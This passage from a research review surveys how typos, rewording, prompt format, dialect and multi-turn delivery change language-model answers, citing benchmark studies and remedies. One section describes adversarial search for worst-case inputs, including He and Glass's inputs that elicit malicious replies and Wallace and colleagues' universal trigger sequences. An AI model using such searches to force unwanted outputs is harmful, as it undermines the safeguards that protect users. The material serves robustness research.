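The result is suggestive, but a high upper limit on the change in the output doesn't mean that a large change will occur. The states may also get larger in later layers, which would increase the distances between them. Forcing two states to match was always likely to bring the outputs closer, so that test confirms that an edit acts through the states but doesn't explain why they diverge. The largest model tested had only four billion weights.

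A second approach breaks the model's score for the right answer into contributions from groups of words. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) call each contribution an interaction. For the phrase "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, the interaction is the score with both words visible, minus the score with only "green", minus the score with only "hand", plus the score with neither. If the two words affect the score only separately, the interaction is zero. Larger groups follow the same pattern of adding and subtracting.

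In one example, a model had to choose which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the text around the question switched its choice from the right answer to a wrong one. The combined contribution of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. In several open models that Qin and colleagues examined, about half of the important interactions between words reversed sign when such a change altered the answer. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of these interactions at least doubled, shrank by at least half or reversed sign.

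What happens inside the network can therefore change a good deal even when the answer doesn't, which fits the margin argument. The method doesn't show that the network reasons in these groups, though, because the sums match the model's score by construction for any network. Qin and colleagues also compared 50 open models and found that sensitivity was lower with instruction tuning, more weights, worked examples in the prompt, and a design that uses every weight in every calculation. Mixture-of-experts models instead send each token through a few of many subnetworks. Qin and colleagues suggest that a small edit may send the text through different subnetworks, but this is a conjecture.

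Most harmless edits don't change the answer. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) looked for cases where a paraphrase switched a medical model's answer between yes and no. Only 0.16% of the pairs in its standard test set did this, so the researchers had to build a special collection of 158 such cases to study.

### One different token can redirect the reply

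Each chosen token becomes input for the next step, so a single changed token gives the model a different text to continue. If an edit to the input has a 0.2% chance of changing the choice at each step, a 500-token reply has a 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of staying the same throughout. About 63% of replies of that length would therefore diverge, compared with under 10% of 50-token replies.

A rate of 0.2% is plausible. *MarginGate* (2026) counted reversals in identical prompts when only the number of other requests on the server varied, and stopped counting once two replies diverged. It found rates between 0.32% and 1.27% per token across four open models and three benchmarks. Even the lowest of these would make about 80% of 500-token replies diverge if the chance were the same at every token. In practice, reversals are concentrated at near ties between candidate tokens. The sources give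 no equivalent rate for edited prompts.

Many of the divergent replies are still correct. An assistant may open with "Certainly" in one reply and "Sure" in another, but the customer's order is cancelled either way. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that where a model is most uncertain, it is often choosing between equivalents, such as "company" and "company's". Jain and colleagues had a model write programs from prompts that differed only in how the text was split into tokens. The correct programs varied widely in structure, and the model solved some tasks only when the prompt was split in an unusual way. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) expects most alternative tokens to change only the surface of a text and a few to lead to a different outcome.

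A few tokens can matter a lot. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) located single tokens in maths solutions after which the chance of reaching the right answer dropped sharply. When Llama-3.1-8B continued from the first such token, it reached the right answer 23% of the time, compared with 60% when that token was removed. The researchers chose these tokens for the damage they did, so the figures don't measure the effect of a typical token.

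A model can also recover. In one solution from the same study, the chance of success fell twice, then rose again after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected itself. Larger models seem better at this. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the start of a solution containing a false calculation, such as 9 × 4 = 15, and had them finish it. Small models lost 50–60% of their accuracy, and large ones far less. Irrelevant extra steps reduced accuracy by no more than 6%, even in the small models. A false calculation is a cruder fault than most reversals, but the test shows how heavily a small model can rely on text already in its context.

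### Learned shortcuts

Near ties and feedback explain how an edit changes an answer, but not why a model gives weight to something irrelevant. One likely reason is that it learned a shortcut, a feature that predicted the answer in the training data without determining it. Suppose nearly every customer in a shop's transcripts who wrote "refund" got one. A model trained on them could predict refunds well from that word alone. It might then mishandle "can I have my money back", which lacks the word (over-sensitivity), and offer a refund to someone who writes "I don't want a refund, just a replacement" (over-stability).

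Researchers have caught particular models doing this. The contradiction detector that Nie and colleagues trained still reported contradictions after they had deleted the conflicting messages. In current models, a good example is the name of a function in a programming problem. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, took 50 problems from LeetCode, a public practice site, and deleted more and more of each description. With the descriptive function name left in, the models' programs still passed the site's tests about 85% of the time, even after the heaviest deletions. When the researchers replaced the name with the neutral word "solved", the median fell to 65%. (They put the heaviest deletion at 90% of the text, but removing a tenth of what remains ten times over, as they describe, would leave about a third.)

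A function name is a reasonable clue when the description is missing. It becomes a harmful shortcut only when it outweighs a conflicting description. The experiment also can't rule out that the models saw these public problems in training and recalled the solutions from whatever cue was left. Shortcuts remain a plausible explanation for the everyday sensitivity of current models to rewording, but nobody has demonstrated this in general. Demonstrating it would require knowing which features predicted the answers in the training data.

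### Searching for the worst input

Few ordinary typos happen to hit a narrow margin or remove a feature the model relies on, but someone who wants the system to fail can look for the ones that do. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, express the difference between average-case and worst-case failure in two formulas. If *L*(*x*) is a measure of how wrong the model is on input *x*, then

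$$\text{risk} = \mathbb{E}_x\,[L(x)], \qquad \text{adversarial risk} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \epsilon} L(x')\Big]$$

The first is the average error over natural inputs. The second is the average error after replacing each input with the most damaging version *x′* within a distance ε of it. For text, that distance might be one changed word or two typos.

Finding the change that pushes the model furthest toward an unwanted output is a search problem. A program makes a change, checks whether the model has moved closer to that output, and uses the result to choose the next change. Someone with access to the weights can calculate which changes are promising, while an outsider has to submit inputs and compare the replies. Unguided trial and error also works if failures are common enough. If one harmless rewording in a thousand causes a failure, somebody who tries 3,000 independent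 rewordings has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that does.

He and Glass applied this kind of search to sequence-to-sequence dialogue models in 2018. They listed malicious replies and found inputs that made a model likely to produce a significant number of them. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues described universal triggers, short sequences of tokens that push a model towards a chosen output when added to many different inputs. Many of these sequences look like nonsense to people. Ismailov and Asanova read them as a sign that models rely on superficial patterns, since a meaningless sequence can hardly work by changing the meaning of the surrounding text.

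### When an edit should change the answer

Ismailov and Asanova mainly studied the opposite fault, in which a model keeps its old answer even though the task has changed. In another part of their experiment, they changed one decisive word in a programming problem, such as "max" to "min", so that the old solution should no longer be right. They also replaced ordinary words with obscure jargon, such as "characters" with "phonemes". They made up to ten successive edits to each problem, once with its original function name and once with the neutral one. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 11,853 programs in all. The researchers ran every program against the tests for the unedited problem, so a pass suggested that the model was still solving the original problem.

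| Edit | Passed the old tests, original function name | Passed the old tests, neutral name |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive word changed | 46% | 34% |
| Jargon substituted | 56% | 46% |

When the function kept its original name, nearly half of the programs still solved the old problem after a change meant to reverse it. These figures pool all the stages from one edit to ten. By the tenth edit, the pass rate for decisive words was below 30% for most of the models without extended reasoning. The function name clearly influenced the results, but keeping "max" in the name above a description that uses "min" makes the instructions contradictory, and a human programmer might hesitate over them too.

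The remaining 54% did not necessarily adapt. A program that failed the old tests might have solved the new problem or might have been broken, and the models failed about 8–15% of the original problems even without edits. Passing the old tests doesn't prove that a program ignored the edit either, because another language model wrote the edits, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the new problems may have been compatible with the old tests. The study therefore shows that over-stability exists in recent models but gives only a rough idea of how common it is.

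Models that reason at length before answering did no better. Their sensitivity to a changed word differed from that of their ordinary counterparts by 1.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though the study's abstract describes them as less sensitive. On jargon, they kept to the old solution 4 points more often, a statistically significant difference. Their written reasoning often changed a lot while the program still passed the old tests. One model wrote that "characters" now meant morphemes but still counted the stretches of text between spaces.

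Training a model to ignore harmless edits could make it more likely to miss small edits that matter. Suppose the two leading logits differ by 0.1. A typo raises the second relative to the first by 0.2, and changing "max" to "min" raises it by 1.5, so both edits reverse the model's choice. If training on typos and paraphrases widens the gap to 2, neither edit reverses the choice, even though changing "max" to "min" should. A model can satisfy such training by becoming less responsive to all small edits, because the training examples don't penalise it for missing the ones that matter.

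Ismailov and Asanova argue that the same filtering hides both harmless and decisive edits, but they trained no models, so this is still a conjecture for current systems. One remedy is to include small edits that change the right answer, as Niu and Bansal did with negations and antonyms. Testers can similarly give the model both the "max" and "min" versions of a problem and check each program against the correct results for its own version.

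## What typos, rewording and prompt format do to current models

Early tests found that a prompt's layout can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) built FormatSpread, a tool that tests a model on the same questions in many layouts, varying only details such as capital letters, spacing and separators. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports in its review that they found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between layouts with the same meaning. The review also cites work by Cao and colleagues on Llama-2-70B-chat, in which the worst prompt scored 9% and the best scored 45 points higher.

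Both figures describe extremes, because they compare the best prompt with the worst. Some of the gap may also have come from how answers were scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT and Gemini models, with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. They traced much of the apparent sensitivity to two scoring methods. One is rigid matching, which might mark "the second option" wrong because the answer key has "B". The other is log-likelihood scoring, which checks which listed answer the model gives the highest probability instead of reading a reply. They concluded that modern models are more robust to prompt templates than researchers had believed.

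Studies from 2026 use newer models and more kinds of edit. They all find that heavy misspelling still lowers scores by several points. Their results on rewording differ, partly because they reworded the questions in different ways.

### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a project led by Meta, edited the questions of eight existing benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice tests: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two are HumanEval, where the model writes short programs, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The edits fall into four groups:

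- **Word-level:** typos, dropped function words, merged or split words, and extra spaces.
- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
- **Augmentation:** an added persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrasing:** GPT-4o rewrites the question with new vocabulary, new syntax or no fixed rule.

Romanou and colleagues count an edit as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. They checked this most closely for the four riskiest edits: typos, dropped words, merges and splits. For each edit on each multiple-choice benchmark, three experts labelled 35 examples and GPT-5 judged 100, for a GPT-5 total of 2,400. GPT-5 found five edits that failed to preserve meaning. Splitting up "greater than", for instance, can destroy the logic of a question.

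An edit can preserve meaning and still be unrealistic. The default typo setting gives every word a 50% chance of being misspelled. Few customers misspell that many words, so the typo results are closer to a stress test than to a sample of real messages.

The table shows accuracy on the unedited multiple-choice questions, followed by the percentage points lost to the most damaging edit in each group.

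| Model | Unedited accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
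| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the worst in its group, so the typical loss is smaller. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points to runs of extra spaces, but 4.3 to typos and 1.9 to merged words.

Paraphrasing, which customers do all the time, lowered most models' scores by about a point or less, and both Llama 3.1 models improved by two or three points. Romanou and colleagues consider it possible that models cope well with rewording, but also that GPT-4o's paraphrases made the questions easier by using more standard language. GPT-5 lost more, but with only six benchmarks the 95% confidence interval for its loss runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points. It also ran with minimal reasoning, which probably explains why it scored below Qwen3 8B on the unedited questions, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-5 with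 its normal reasoning.

According to the study's summary, the largest average loss was about 21%. The closest match in the table is Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when quotation marks surrounded the text, a drop of 21.6 points, or half its score. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the same padding reduced its score to 10.7%, which is worse than random guessing among four or five options. The scoring software accepted only answers inside a particular tag, so the model probably gave many answers in a form that the software couldn't read. That would still be a problem for an operator whose code reads the model's output, but a different one from the model no longer understanding the question.

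The models also failed on form in the programming tests. After word-level edits, Qwen3 32B's score on HumanEval fell from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the errors into their programs, writing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, so the code could not run even though its logic was intact.

Edits also affect comparisons between models. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each task before and after each edit, and the ranking changed in 63% of cases. Even a single swap between two neighbours counts as a change, so Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, better shows the size of the changes. One such swap in a list of six lowers it to 0.94. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation was 0.91 after adding spaces around punctuation, 0.82 after typos and 0.63 after padding with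 line breaks. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

### Splitting the variance

A benchmark score mixes hard questions with unlucky wordings. To separate them, Romanou and colleagues record a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one, then split the variance of these results. If *mᵢ* is the share of wordings on which the model gets question *i* right, then

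$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) \;=\; \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i(m_i)}_{\text{item difficulty}} \;+\; \underbrace{\operatorname{Mean}_i\big[m_i(1-m_i)\big]}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

Here is an invented example with four questions and four wordings:

| Question | Original | Typos | Extra spaces | Paraphrase | *mᵢ* | *mᵢ*(1 − *mᵢ*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
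| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model answers half of the 16 prompts correctly, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average of the last column is 0.125, and the variance of the *mᵢ* column is also 0.125. Prompt sensitivity therefore accounts for half the variance, so the brittleness score is 50%. Question A is easy and D is hard whatever the wording, but whether the model answers B and C correctly depends on the wording.

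In the real data, prompt sensitivity accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. A high share does not mean that a model fails often. Suppose a model answers 15 of the 16 prompts correctly and fails only one wording of one question. The total variance is 0.059, and prompt sensitivity makes up 0.047 of it, so the brittleness score is 80% even though the model is right 94% of the time.

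Single runs are a limitation here too, because if a model would have answered differently on a second attempt at the same prompt, the method counts that difference as prompt sensitivity. Romanou and colleagues therefore call their figure an upper bound.

### Support cases, output formats and the order of a prompt

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for the software company ServiceNow on tasks closer to customer support than multiple-choice questions are. The models summarised support cases and chats, answered questions from documents and extracted details from requests to fill in a form. GPT-4.1 generated the materials from 420 IT problems, such as a proxy server that blocks file syncing.

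Most of these tasks have no single correct answer, so the researchers compared a model's answer to the original prompt with its answer to the changed one:

1. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, rates how similar the two answers are in content, from 3 (the same) to 1 (major differences).
2. If the rating is below 3, the researchers score both answers for quality. In the first three tasks the judge does this, rating qualities such as completeness and faithfulness to the source. Form-filling uses automatic matching.
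3. The content delta is the share of all pairs with a rating below 3. The quality delta is the share of *those* pairs in which any quality score differs.

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \Delta_{\text{content}} \times \Delta_{\text{quality}}$$

Suppose 50 of 100 pairs differ in content, and 15 of those 50 also differ in quality. The score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85, because 15 of the 100 pairs differ in both ways. Improvements in quality lower the score too, so a model would be scored as less robust if a reordered prompt led it to include a step it had previously missed.

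| What changed | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same prompt twice) | 94.3 |
| Spelling, punctuation, spacing, capitals, tone or phrasing | 85.5 |
| Output format, such as JSON or XML | 84.0 |
| Input in one language, answer in another | 82.1 |
| Whole exchange in a language other than English | 79.2 |
| Order of the prompt's parts | 76.3 |

The first row is the proper baseline, since even identical prompts gave different answers nearly 6% of the time. By comparison, everyday variation in users' writing lowered scores by about 9 points. Reordering the prompt, which the operator's engineers do rather than the customers, lowered them by 18. The reordering result includes GPT OSS 20B and 120B, whose positional scores varied by about 20 points between runs.

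Some failures were specific to one format. Gemma 3 12B produced no valid XML, and Ministral 3 8B scored 92 with JSON but 58 with YAML, another common data format. GPT-5.2 scored between 90 and 92 with every format. An operator could therefore use any of the formats with GPT-5.2 but would need to test each one with Ministral.

Despite the YAML problem, Ministral 3 8B came third overall with 89.4, behind GPT-5.2 (91.0) and GPT-4.1 (90.2) and ahead of the much larger GPT OSS 120B (87.3). Llama 3.1 8B, the same size as Ministral, came last with 69.5. Bogavelli and colleagues conclude that training and architecture can matter more than size. They did not vary either one, but the gap between the two 8B models cannot be due to size.

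The scoring also helps explain Ministral's ranking. Changed prompts altered the content of its answers 29% of the time, compared with 14% for GPT-5.2. But when the content differed, a quality score differed in only 34% of Ministral's pairs, compared with 63% of GPT-5.2's. A model whose answers are all equally mediocre would do well on this measure, because the formula doesn't include how good they are. The overall scores also match averages over all six rows of the table, including the row for unchanged prompts, where Ministral was the steadiest model. Without that row, its average falls to 87.5, level with GPT-5 Mini. GPT-4.1's second place also deserves some caution, because that model wrote the test materials and judged the answers.

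### Synonyms and sentence structure

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested changes of vocabulary separately from changes of grammar. They had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite three benchmarks, once by substituting synonyms and once by rearranging sentences, for example from active to passive. They then tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The last two columns show Kendall's τ, which compares the models' rankings before and after the rewriting. A value of 1 means the order stayed the same.

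| Benchmark | Loss from synonyms | Loss from grammar | τ, synonyms | τ, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, %) | 7.7 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD, finding answers in a passage (F1, out of 100) | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA, advice on clinical cases (out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The 7.7-point loss on MMLU is hard to reconcile with *Brittlebench*, where new vocabulary lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and the Qwen models by less than a point on a set of tests that included MMLU. A sample question suggests that the difference may arise because the rewording damaged some questions. It asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others. Llama changed the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", and changed "Expectancy-value", the name of another theory, to "Anticipation-benefit",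 although Kostić and colleagues had instructed it to leave technical terms alone. A student who knew the subject might hesitate over the new options too. Some of the loss therefore probably comes from damaged questions, and the smaller figures for grammar are more reliable evidence about harmless rewording.

The rankings look more stable here than in *Brittlebench*, mostly because the two studies report them differently. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.98 means that two or three pairs changed places, which *Brittlebench* would count as a changed ranking. On SQuAD and AMEGA, the grammar edits reversed about 16 pairs, enough to matter to a company choosing between two models with similar scores.

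*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) warns that small changes in phrasing can produce harmful medical advice, but the effects it measured are milder than that warning suggests. On samples of 100 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5's rate of valid responses fell from 99% to 96% after clinical synonyms replaced terms in the question, and to 94% after changes to sentence structure. Llama 3 and three medical models showed similar drops. In one example, a restructured question led a model to change its diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to pulmonary edema. But the method for changing structure also swapped medical terms for related ones, which can change a question's meaning. All the models in the main comparison are several generations old, so the study is weak evidence about models a hospital would deploy now.

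### Other languages and dialects

Customers also write in different languages. In the test by Bogavelli and colleagues, changing the prompt and answer from English to another language left GPT-5.2 at 89, while Llama 3.1 8B fell to 57. Llama fell to 53 when the input was in one language and the answer had to be in another. The eight languages were mostly western European, plus Japanese. Linguists checked the translated prompts, but nobody checked the machine translations of the support cases, so some of the loss could come from bad translation. The score also doesn't measure the direction of a change, so it can't show which customers got worse answers.

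Variation within English is harder for an operator to notice, because the customer and the assistant appear to be using the same language. *PARSE* (Lacalamita, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-7B recommend films and rate how appropriate it was to share certain information in education. Rewriting the prompts with isolated grammatical features of non-standard English had little effect. Typos and full dialect rewrites had a larger effect, pushing all three models towards more generic, higher-rated films and more restrictive privacy ratings.

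When typos or dialect change a model's answers, a consistent shift is more worrying than random variation because people who write in a certain way keep getting different service, which could put them at a lasting disadvantage. The evidence is limited, though, because the models tested are small or old and a language model wrote the dialect versions.

The difference probably comes partly from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Lacalamita cites an experiment by Ryan and colleagues in which models identified the intent of American, Nigerian and Indian English speakers in dialogue. Alignment, the stage of training that fits a model to human preferences, improved performance overall but helped most with American English, so the gap between the dialects grew from about 1% to as much as 17.1%. Lacalamita also cites Mire and colleagues, who found that the reward models used in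 such training give lower scores to text in African American Language than to equivalent text in standard American English.

### Do larger models or longer reasoning help?

Some evidence suggests that larger models are more robust. In the ServiceNow tests, robustness rose within the GPT-5 family from 84.4 for Nano to 88.6 for Mini and 91.0 for GPT-5.2. It also rose with size in the Gemma 3 and GPT OSS families.

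Other studies find no such benefit from size. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear link between size and robustness to noise in small open models. Phi-4's score on a test of multi-step reasoning fell more than those of smaller models, and Gemma-2-2B scored higher on one benchmark with typos than without. In *Brittlebench*, the worst word-level edits lowered scores by 7 to 9.5 points in every open model from 4 billion to 70 billion weights.

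Kostić and colleagues report that larger models lost more on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and points lost. This is mostly because the loss was measured in points. Gemma-3-270M, for example, scored only 13% on the original questions, so it had few points to lose. Every model with at least three billion weights lost between 10% and 15% of its original score when words were replaced with synonyms, with no obvious advantage for large or small models. On the other two benchmarks, larger models lost less. Together, the results suggest that size helps with some edits, such as a reordered prompt, but does little for misspelled words.

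The other proposed fix is to have the model reason before answering. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without written reasoning on three of the more damaging word-level edits. Reasoning raised accuracy overall, but the edits still lowered accuracy by 2.4 points with reasoning, compared with 2.8 points without it.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found that it could even make things worse. They put one typo in each of 10% of the words, which is closer to how a hurried customer types than the default in *Brittlebench* is. Each typo either replaced a character with its neighbour on the keyboard ("expkains") or swapped two adjacent characters ("meltde"). The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks of reading, common sense and maths.

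| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. That is plausible, but each GPT figure is based on only 400 questions. GPT-5.4's two modes differ by 5.7 points on neighbouring-key typos, about twice the standard error of that difference, so the test needs repeating before anyone switches reasoning off.

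Some of the losses occur because a typo changes the problem itself. On maths problems that four open models had previously solved, swapped characters led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when they hit a number and 33% of the time when they didn't. Swapping the digits of 16, for example, gives 61, and a model that correctly solves the changed problem is marked wrong. The 33% rate is still high for misspellings that a human reader would barely notice. Spoken fillers such as "um" and "you know" had almost no effect on the open models, even though they made the prompts longer.

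GPT-5.4 is the newest model in any of these studies, and none of them covers the strongest models of late 2026. Their results on size and reasoning are mixed, which is a reason not to assume that newer models are immune.

### Remedies

"Averaging over prompts" can mean either scoring a model on several wordings and reporting the average, or sending the model several rewordings of a customer's question and taking the most common answer. Mizrahi and colleagues recommended the first in 2024 after a study of 20 models on 39 tasks. It makes comparisons between models fairer but doesn't improve the answers customers get. The second can improve them. If each wording independently has an 80% chance of success, a majority of five is right 94% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, voting lowers the success rate to 32%. In practice, wordings of the same question tend to fail together, so the gain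 would be smaller. Neither *Brittlebench* nor the ServiceNow study measured this gain, and the operator would be paying for five calls instead of one.

The operator can also look for a better standing prompt. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variations and reports a regular relationship between a prompt's average performance and its stability. Some link is automatic when answers are marked right or wrong, because the results of a prompt that nearly always succeeds can't vary much. Adding worked examples to the prompt is less dependable. In *Brittlebench*, worked examples reduced the number of points Llama 3.3 70B lost to typos from 7.5 to 6.2, but increased Qwen3 32B's loss from 7.5 to 18.3.

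Correcting typos before the model reads the message worked poorly when Zhu and colleagues tried it. They ran a spell-checker on 100 misspelled questions in each of four conditions before passing them to Llama 3.1 8B. Compared with leaving the typos in, the number of correct answers changed by +3, −1, +2 and −4, a net change of zero. A spell-checker can replace a harmless fragment with a real but wrong word, which leaves the model no sign of the error. Warning the model that the text might contain errors made results worse in all four conditions.

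Having the model correct its own input was riskier still. This recovered half of the accuracy lost to neighbouring-key typos in maths problems. But on a reading test, the model rewrote the passage that the questions depended on, and accuracy fell from 73% to 13%. Llama 3.3 70B did better as the corrector, restoring all of the lost accuracy in one condition and making no difference in the other three. The study did not test a frontier model in this role.

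Cleaning up messages with ordinary code is safer, though it covers fewer cases. Code can strip stray quotation marks and blank lines from the ends of a message, which would exactly undo the padding in *Brittlebench*. No clean-up can correct a mistyped order number, because a number with two digits swapped still looks like an order number, so the assistant has to read it back to the customer.

The third approach is to train the model on varied wording. Niu and Bansal's older dialogue model did better on both edited and unedited conversations after they trained it on harmless edits. For current models, Zhu and colleagues also recommend changes during training, since the information needed to repair a typo may no longer be in the message. Kostić and colleagues suggest penalising a model during training when it answers synonymous questions differently. Neither group has tested its proposal. The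 dialect results suggest that the training examples, and the judgments of which replies are best, should cover the ways customers write.

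## Why models go wrong in long conversations

The tests of typos and rewording put a whole request into one message, but customers often spread a request over several. For example, a customer may start with "I need to change my booking" and then add the date, the destination and the budget. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same tasks both ways and found that the models did much worse when the information arrived bit by bit. Several later studies reuse their test.

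### A snowball problem in five messages

One of the tasks is a school maths problem about a boy called Jay, who wants 60 snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. Melting costs him eight an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. Laban and colleagues cut the problem into five pieces, which they call shards:

1. How long until Jay is ready?
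2. His opponent is his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The first piece always gives the overall aim, and each later piece adds one detail. GPT-4o proposed the pieces, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand. In the test, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the pieces, and in each turn (one user message and the reply to it) it reveals at most one, choosing whichever fits the conversation best. Nobody tells the model under test that more information is coming. The conversation ends when the model gives a right answer or the user runs out of pieces.

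A model that answers after the fourth message will probably give three hours, which is correct given the facts so far. After the fifth message, it should work out the answer again from the start.

Cutting the instructions into pieces and rewording them accounts for a small part of the loss in this test. Laban and colleagues measured this by also giving each model all the pieces in a single message, as a bulleted list. Scores averaged 95.1% of those on the original instructions. If the rewording had lost some vital fact, the models would have failed with the list too. The conversation differs from the list mainly in that the pieces arrive separately, with the model's own replies between them. The loss from rewording was mostly in weaker models, three of which kept only 86–92% of their score.

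The simulated user rewords the pieces a little more during the conversation, which the list can't control for. The researchers therefore read 200 of the conversations and judged that simulation errors had disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2%.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times in each form, at a temperature of 1. If *S* is the set of ten scores, each from 0 to 100, then a model's aptitude *A* and unreliability *U* on that task are

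$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude is roughly the model's best-case score, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst cases. Here is how they work out for ten runs of the snowball problem, where each run scores 100 or 0:

| Correct runs out of ten | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
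| 6 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over many tasks, aptitude and unreliability distinguish a loss of ability from a loss of consistency, much as comparing pass@k with pass^k does. Suppose a model solves nine out of ten tasks on every run and never solves the tenth, so its average and aptitude are both 90 and its unreliability is zero. If it then solves six tasks on every run and never solves the other four, its average and aptitude both fall to 60, and its unreliability stays at zero. If it instead solves each of the original nine tasks on six or seven runs out of ten, its average also falls to about 60, but its aptitude stays at 90 and its unreliability rises to 90.

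The measures are coarse when answers are scored only as right or wrong. As the table shows, a model can drop from ten successes in ten attempts to two with no change in its aptitude score.

### What 15 models lost

The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, making tool calls, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of about twenty documents. The experiment used 600 instructions and more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

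Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same task were typically about 50 points apart.

Versions of the paper report the average loss as 39%, 25 points or 35%. For the relative loss of 39% in the summary, the researchers divided each model's score on instructions given in pieces by its score on the original instructions, and averaged the results. The 25 points in the introduction are an absolute drop from 90% to 65%, which would be a relative loss of only 28%. The 90% and 65% don't match the published scores, which average about 66 for original instructions and 39 for pieces over all models and tasks. But the gap between those averages is about 26 points, or 40%, so the 25 points and the 39% are both about right. The 35% appeared without explanation in the caption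 of the first figure, and Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) changed it to 39% in the conference version.

Stronger models had little advantage. Relative losses ranged from 34% for Llama 4 Scout to about 50% for OLMo 2. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39%.

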